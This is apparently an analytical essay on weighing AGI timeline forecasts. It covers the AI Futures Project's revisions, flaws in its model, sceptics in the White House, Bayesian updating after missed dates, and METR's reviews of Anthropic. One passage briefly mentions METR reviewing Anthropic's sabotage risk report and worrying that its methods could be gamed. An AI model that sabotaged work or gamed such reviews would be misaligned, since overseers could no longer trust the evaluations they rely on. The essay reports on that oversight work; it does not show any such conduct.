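Authors who grade their own predictions have a lot of discretion. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58 and 66 percent, while counting each prediction separately gave 75 or 84, depending on the kind of average. Progress on METR's time horizons was slightly ahead of the path their model implied, but at 66 percent of the path on their published graph, which contained an error. They disclosed the error and chose the less flattering overall figure, which counts in their favour. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent, and in August 2026 to between 70 and 90. They also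 conceded that China had not combined its AI projects into a national effort. The scenario had placed that effort in mid-2026, and it was the part most relevant to the argument for a race.

### Inside knowledge and personal cost

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, and officials tend to assume that someone who has been inside a company knows what is coming. Companies do have evidence that nobody else has. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, disclosed that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though this need not mean eight times as much progress. But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date, and Kokotajlo's is now more than two years old.

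Insiders' forecasts are not obviously better than outsiders'. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research put the chance at around 6 percent. He gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had been more precise and had included earlier milestones that people could check. Officials will soon be able to see which forecast was closer.

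Kokotajlo gained a different kind of credibility when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After press reports, OpenAI said it would not take the shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, since few people would risk so much for a position they did not hold.

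Leaving a company over safety shows that a person sincerely disagrees with it about safety, but not that his forecasts are accurate. He may have learned there to expect that more computation and better algorithms will soon lead to AGI, and that assumption matters most for the date he forecasts. An official who wants a check on OpenAI's view of the future would do better to ask someone who never worked there.

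### Independence

Critics have accused the AI Futures Project of serving opposing interests. Marcus called the scenario "practically marketing materials" for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors fund companies they think are about to build AGI. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed philanthropists who wanted the public to fear AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). The two charges cannot both describe the team's motives, but a forecast can help people its makers oppose.

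The project depends entirely on donations and grants, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*, so it doesn't need to sell anything to AI companies, though its donors have their own views. One of the scenario's writers, Thomas Larsen, had also founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. The team's biographies mention this, so readers can take it into account.

The influence of friends on a forecast is harder to discount. The AI Futures Project published Lifland's recollections of why his AGI forecasts had changed since 2021. In mid-2024 his median moved from 2038 to 2035. He had forgotten exactly why, but thought it was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Few forecasters would admit this. His account is evidence that the close ties Haas saw in epistemic communities can change a forecast without any new facts about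 AI.

### Openness about methods

The team published the code for its 2025 timelines model along with the scenario, and within about two months a computational physicist had used the code to find serious faults in the model. The model started with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate and estimated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. In one version, which the forecasters gave about 40 percent of the weight, the horizon first took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before.

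Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so the doubling times (4.5 months, 4.05, 3.645 and so on) never add up to more than 45 months, however many doublings there are. This version would therefore predict a superhuman coder within 45 months even if the job required a time horizon of a trillion years. The starting point hardly matters either, since an AI that could only manage tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would need about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes and would get there in 44 months. The forecasters had also treated the 10 percent as certain, although the result depended heavily on it, and their write-up gave no equation for the curve.

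Lifland read the critique before it appeared, accepted some of its points and promised changes, though he disagreed with the critic about method. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the team's earlier model in December. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

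Correcting the old model's bad mathematics made the forecast worse in at least one respect. If METR's November 2026 estimate is right, AI was by then speeding up research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the improved model had not predicted. Openness exposed the bad argument but did not show whether the forecast was too early or too late.

A forecaster who publishes code and percentages is easier to criticise than a sceptic who only calls AGI a fantasy, because the sceptic has offered no calculations to check. The many readers who will never open the code may also take its existence as proof of rigour.

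### Eight years of revisions

Lifland and Kokotajlo have published a longer record of how their views changed than most forecasters have. The table gives their median dates for AGI, though they did not always forecast the same milestone, and Kokotajlo's 2018 figure is a guess made later.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
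| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026 they moved their dates earlier again.

Lifland initially forecast late dates for AGI, partly because he assumed that people who worked on AI safety were biased towards short timelines. In 2022 he saw that he had badly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025, after Lifland and a colleague persuaded him that AI would need more time to get from passing benchmarks to doing real work. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier because newly tested models had continued a trend of fast progress and because one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo. The team reminded readers that it had said it would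 update in both directions.

These changes could reflect either honesty or instability, and their pattern helps somewhat in telling which. Forecasters who expect to raise an estimate next year should raise it now, so a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. Lifland moved his estimate earlier every time from 2021 to April 2025. Kokotajlo moved his earlier four times up to 2022, later four times from February 2025 to January 2026, then earlier again. Long runs in one direction suggest that both reacted too slowly to new evidence, though two forecasters are a small sample.

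Readers mostly see the latest change. In January 2026, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described the team as "backpedaling", while crediting Kokotajlo's influence partly to his 2021 essay. Some newspapers had made the reversal look bigger by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. Ten months later, when the dates moved earlier, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 said in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that even the most radical forecasters might be underestimating the speed of progress.

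### The White House and the sceptics

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, and the launch went badly. Two days later Sacks declared in a post that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post. He wrote that these narratives had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind, but that the leading models were instead performing at similar levels, overtaking one another and specialising. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quoted his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, was less cautious, and called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

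Sacks was right about the competition, and more than a year later Kokotajlo himself was describing a race between two companies. But the leading scenario, *AI 2027*, had not put the take-off before 2027. Both believers and skeptics of the scenario would have expected several companies to be competing closely in August 2025, so the competition was not evidence for either side. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 also fell exactly on METR's trend, and warned that the launch might give people like Sacks "a false sense of security".

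In November Kokotajlo wrote that his forecast was now around 2030. According to Marcus, Krishnan noticed and was angry. Marcus thought the White House had been told a false story, and he claimed that national policy had been built around the idea of AGI in 2027, but the record does not support this. The defence law that Congress passed a month or so later ordered a study of AGI without endorsing any date, and the officials closest to Trump had been dismissing the idea since the summer. Marcus also forecast that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

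Sacks kept the same position as the evidence changed. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism about AI could make America lose its lead (Bove, 2026). In September, after the Hugging Face attack and with several AI bills before Congress, he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic". He never gave a probability for his view, so no particular event required him to revise it.

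The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for a year and a half that AI could not do most jobs because it could not learn as people do. In November 2026 he revised his view and forecast superintelligence by 2030, as he now thought that automated research would find ways around the problem. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader who used AI every day at work, saw nothing like this happening, and asked whether Patel had a real job. The reader was relying on first-hand experience, which is probably the most common reason people distrust AGI forecasts. That experience is good evidence about AI in the reader's own job but weak evidence about AI research inside a company.

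Other doubters accepted METR's findings but disputed their implications. Tadepalli largely endorsed the report, then decided that people were changing their minds too quickly. Patel and Tadepalli changed their views in opposite directions, but both explained what had persuaded them, so either is more useful to an official than a critic whose opinion never changes.

### What a missed date shows

If 2027 passes without AGI, many people will say that the forecasters have been refuted. How much credibility the forecasters should lose with an official depends on the probability they gave. Suppose an official thinks two views are equally likely to be right. The first is a hypothetical forecast that has 2027 as the most likely year for AGI and puts the chance of its arriving by the end of that year at 24 percent. The second is a sceptic's view, which puts the chance at 2 percent.

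| | Chance on the forecaster's view | Chance on the sceptic's view | Official's new odds, forecaster to sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by the end of 2027 | 24% | 2% | 92 to 8 |
| AGI does not arrive by then | 76% | 98% | 44 to 56 |

Suppose an official trusts two forecasters equally, and the first gives AGI a 24 percent chance of arriving by a certain date while the second gives it 2 percent. If AGI does not arrive by then, the official's trust in the first forecaster should fall from 50 percent to 76 / (76 + 98), or 44 percent. If it does arrive, that trust should rise to 24 / (24 + 2), or 92 percent. The fall is small because the first forecaster also thought AGI would probably not arrive in time. An official who stops listening to the first forecaster altogether after AGI fails to arrive has cut that trust by 44 percentage points too much.

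Before the deadline, this official should put the chance of AGI arriving at 13 percent, halfway between the two views. The forecaster will therefore probably lose a little credibility, with a small chance that the sceptic loses almost all of theirs instead. This makes scepticism safe for anyone who cares about their short-run reputation, since sceptics will usually look right at the deadline even if the forecaster's view is better.

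Repeated misses do lower a forecaster's credibility. Suppose a reader starts out finding a forecaster and a sceptic equally credible. The forecaster gives AGI a 24 percent chance of arriving in each of three successive periods, the sceptic gives it 2 percent, and it does not arrive in any of them. The forecaster's share of the reader's confidence falls from 50 percent to 44, then 38, then 32.

By November 2026 the AI Futures Project had put much more of its credibility at risk by giving a 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI before 2028. If AGI did not arrive by then, the 35 percent forecast would move an official from even odds on the team to 40 to 60 against it, and the 65 percent forecast would move the odds to 26 to 74. That would be a serious loss of credibility but not a refutation. The same year would also test the team's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher, unless governments or companies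 had deliberately slowed AI development. In that case, the forecasters' opponents would probably still count the untested forecast as a failure.

An official can judge the team's model before the deadline, because the speed-up that METR reported already counts against it. The team announced this failure itself. The model had been too cautious, so people who worry about AI took the error as a warning, whereas a similar error in the other direction had been reported as a retreat. The public seems to judge forecasters more by the direction of their mistakes than by the size.

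### Evaluators who check claims for others

An official who cannot judge a forecaster may be able to rely on an organisation that checks some of the evidence. METR has examined Anthropic more and more closely. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff worked from redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's report and other material that Anthropic chose to share. They thought at the time that their methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

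In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the risks from automating its own research and concluded that the company had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR also noted that much of the other evidence was not public, though its reviewers had seen some of it through other work with the company. An evaluator gains credibility by publishing a verdict like this about a company that gives it access, much as an employee does by speaking against an employer.

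METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the November report, examining internal data and interviewing employees, according to 凤凰网. Their main measure was a combined score on many tests, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward, or 1.9 times as fast. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also concluded that faster growth in the computing power used for training could not explain the change, but the passages Anthropic removed included the specific evidence for this.

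The report changed many more minds than the companies' own statements had. Mowshowitz was exasperated, and asked whether people had really needed "three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their pace. Many apparently did, which was reasonable because the companies had an interest in the answer. Anthropic had said it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that the company had already passed it. Days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny hurried the company, though it may have been about to make the announcement anyway.

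METR is not independent of the forecasters, however. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, so an official who hears from both METR and the AI Futures Project is hearing from one social circle, even if METR's measurements are sound.

Evaluators can check some parts of an argument about timelines much better than others.

| Claim | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| A finished model can do a certain task | Test it |
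| A company's models are improving faster than before | Measure it with internal data, within a wide range |
| AI caused most of the speed-up | Interview staff, rule out other causes and make a judgement |
| The speed-up will continue | Look for obstacles |
| Automated research will lead to AGI by a given date | Very little |

On the third claim, METR could only guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and Tadepalli suspects that a good part of it came from more computing power for experiments, as opposed to training. On the fourth, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. That is useful, but an obstacle that appears only when AI has taken over most of the research would not be visible yet.

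The UK AI Security Institute is closer to officials than METR, because it is part of the British government. Ministers set it up in 2023, and in late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. It can give ministers evidence that a company redacts from public reports to keep it from competitors. But it began without legal power to demand anything, and tested the models that companies agreed to hand over. Those tests show what AI can do now. To check a claim about acceleration, the institute would need what METR had at Anthropic, including internal data and time with the staff. It would need this from several companies to know whether Anthropic was typical.
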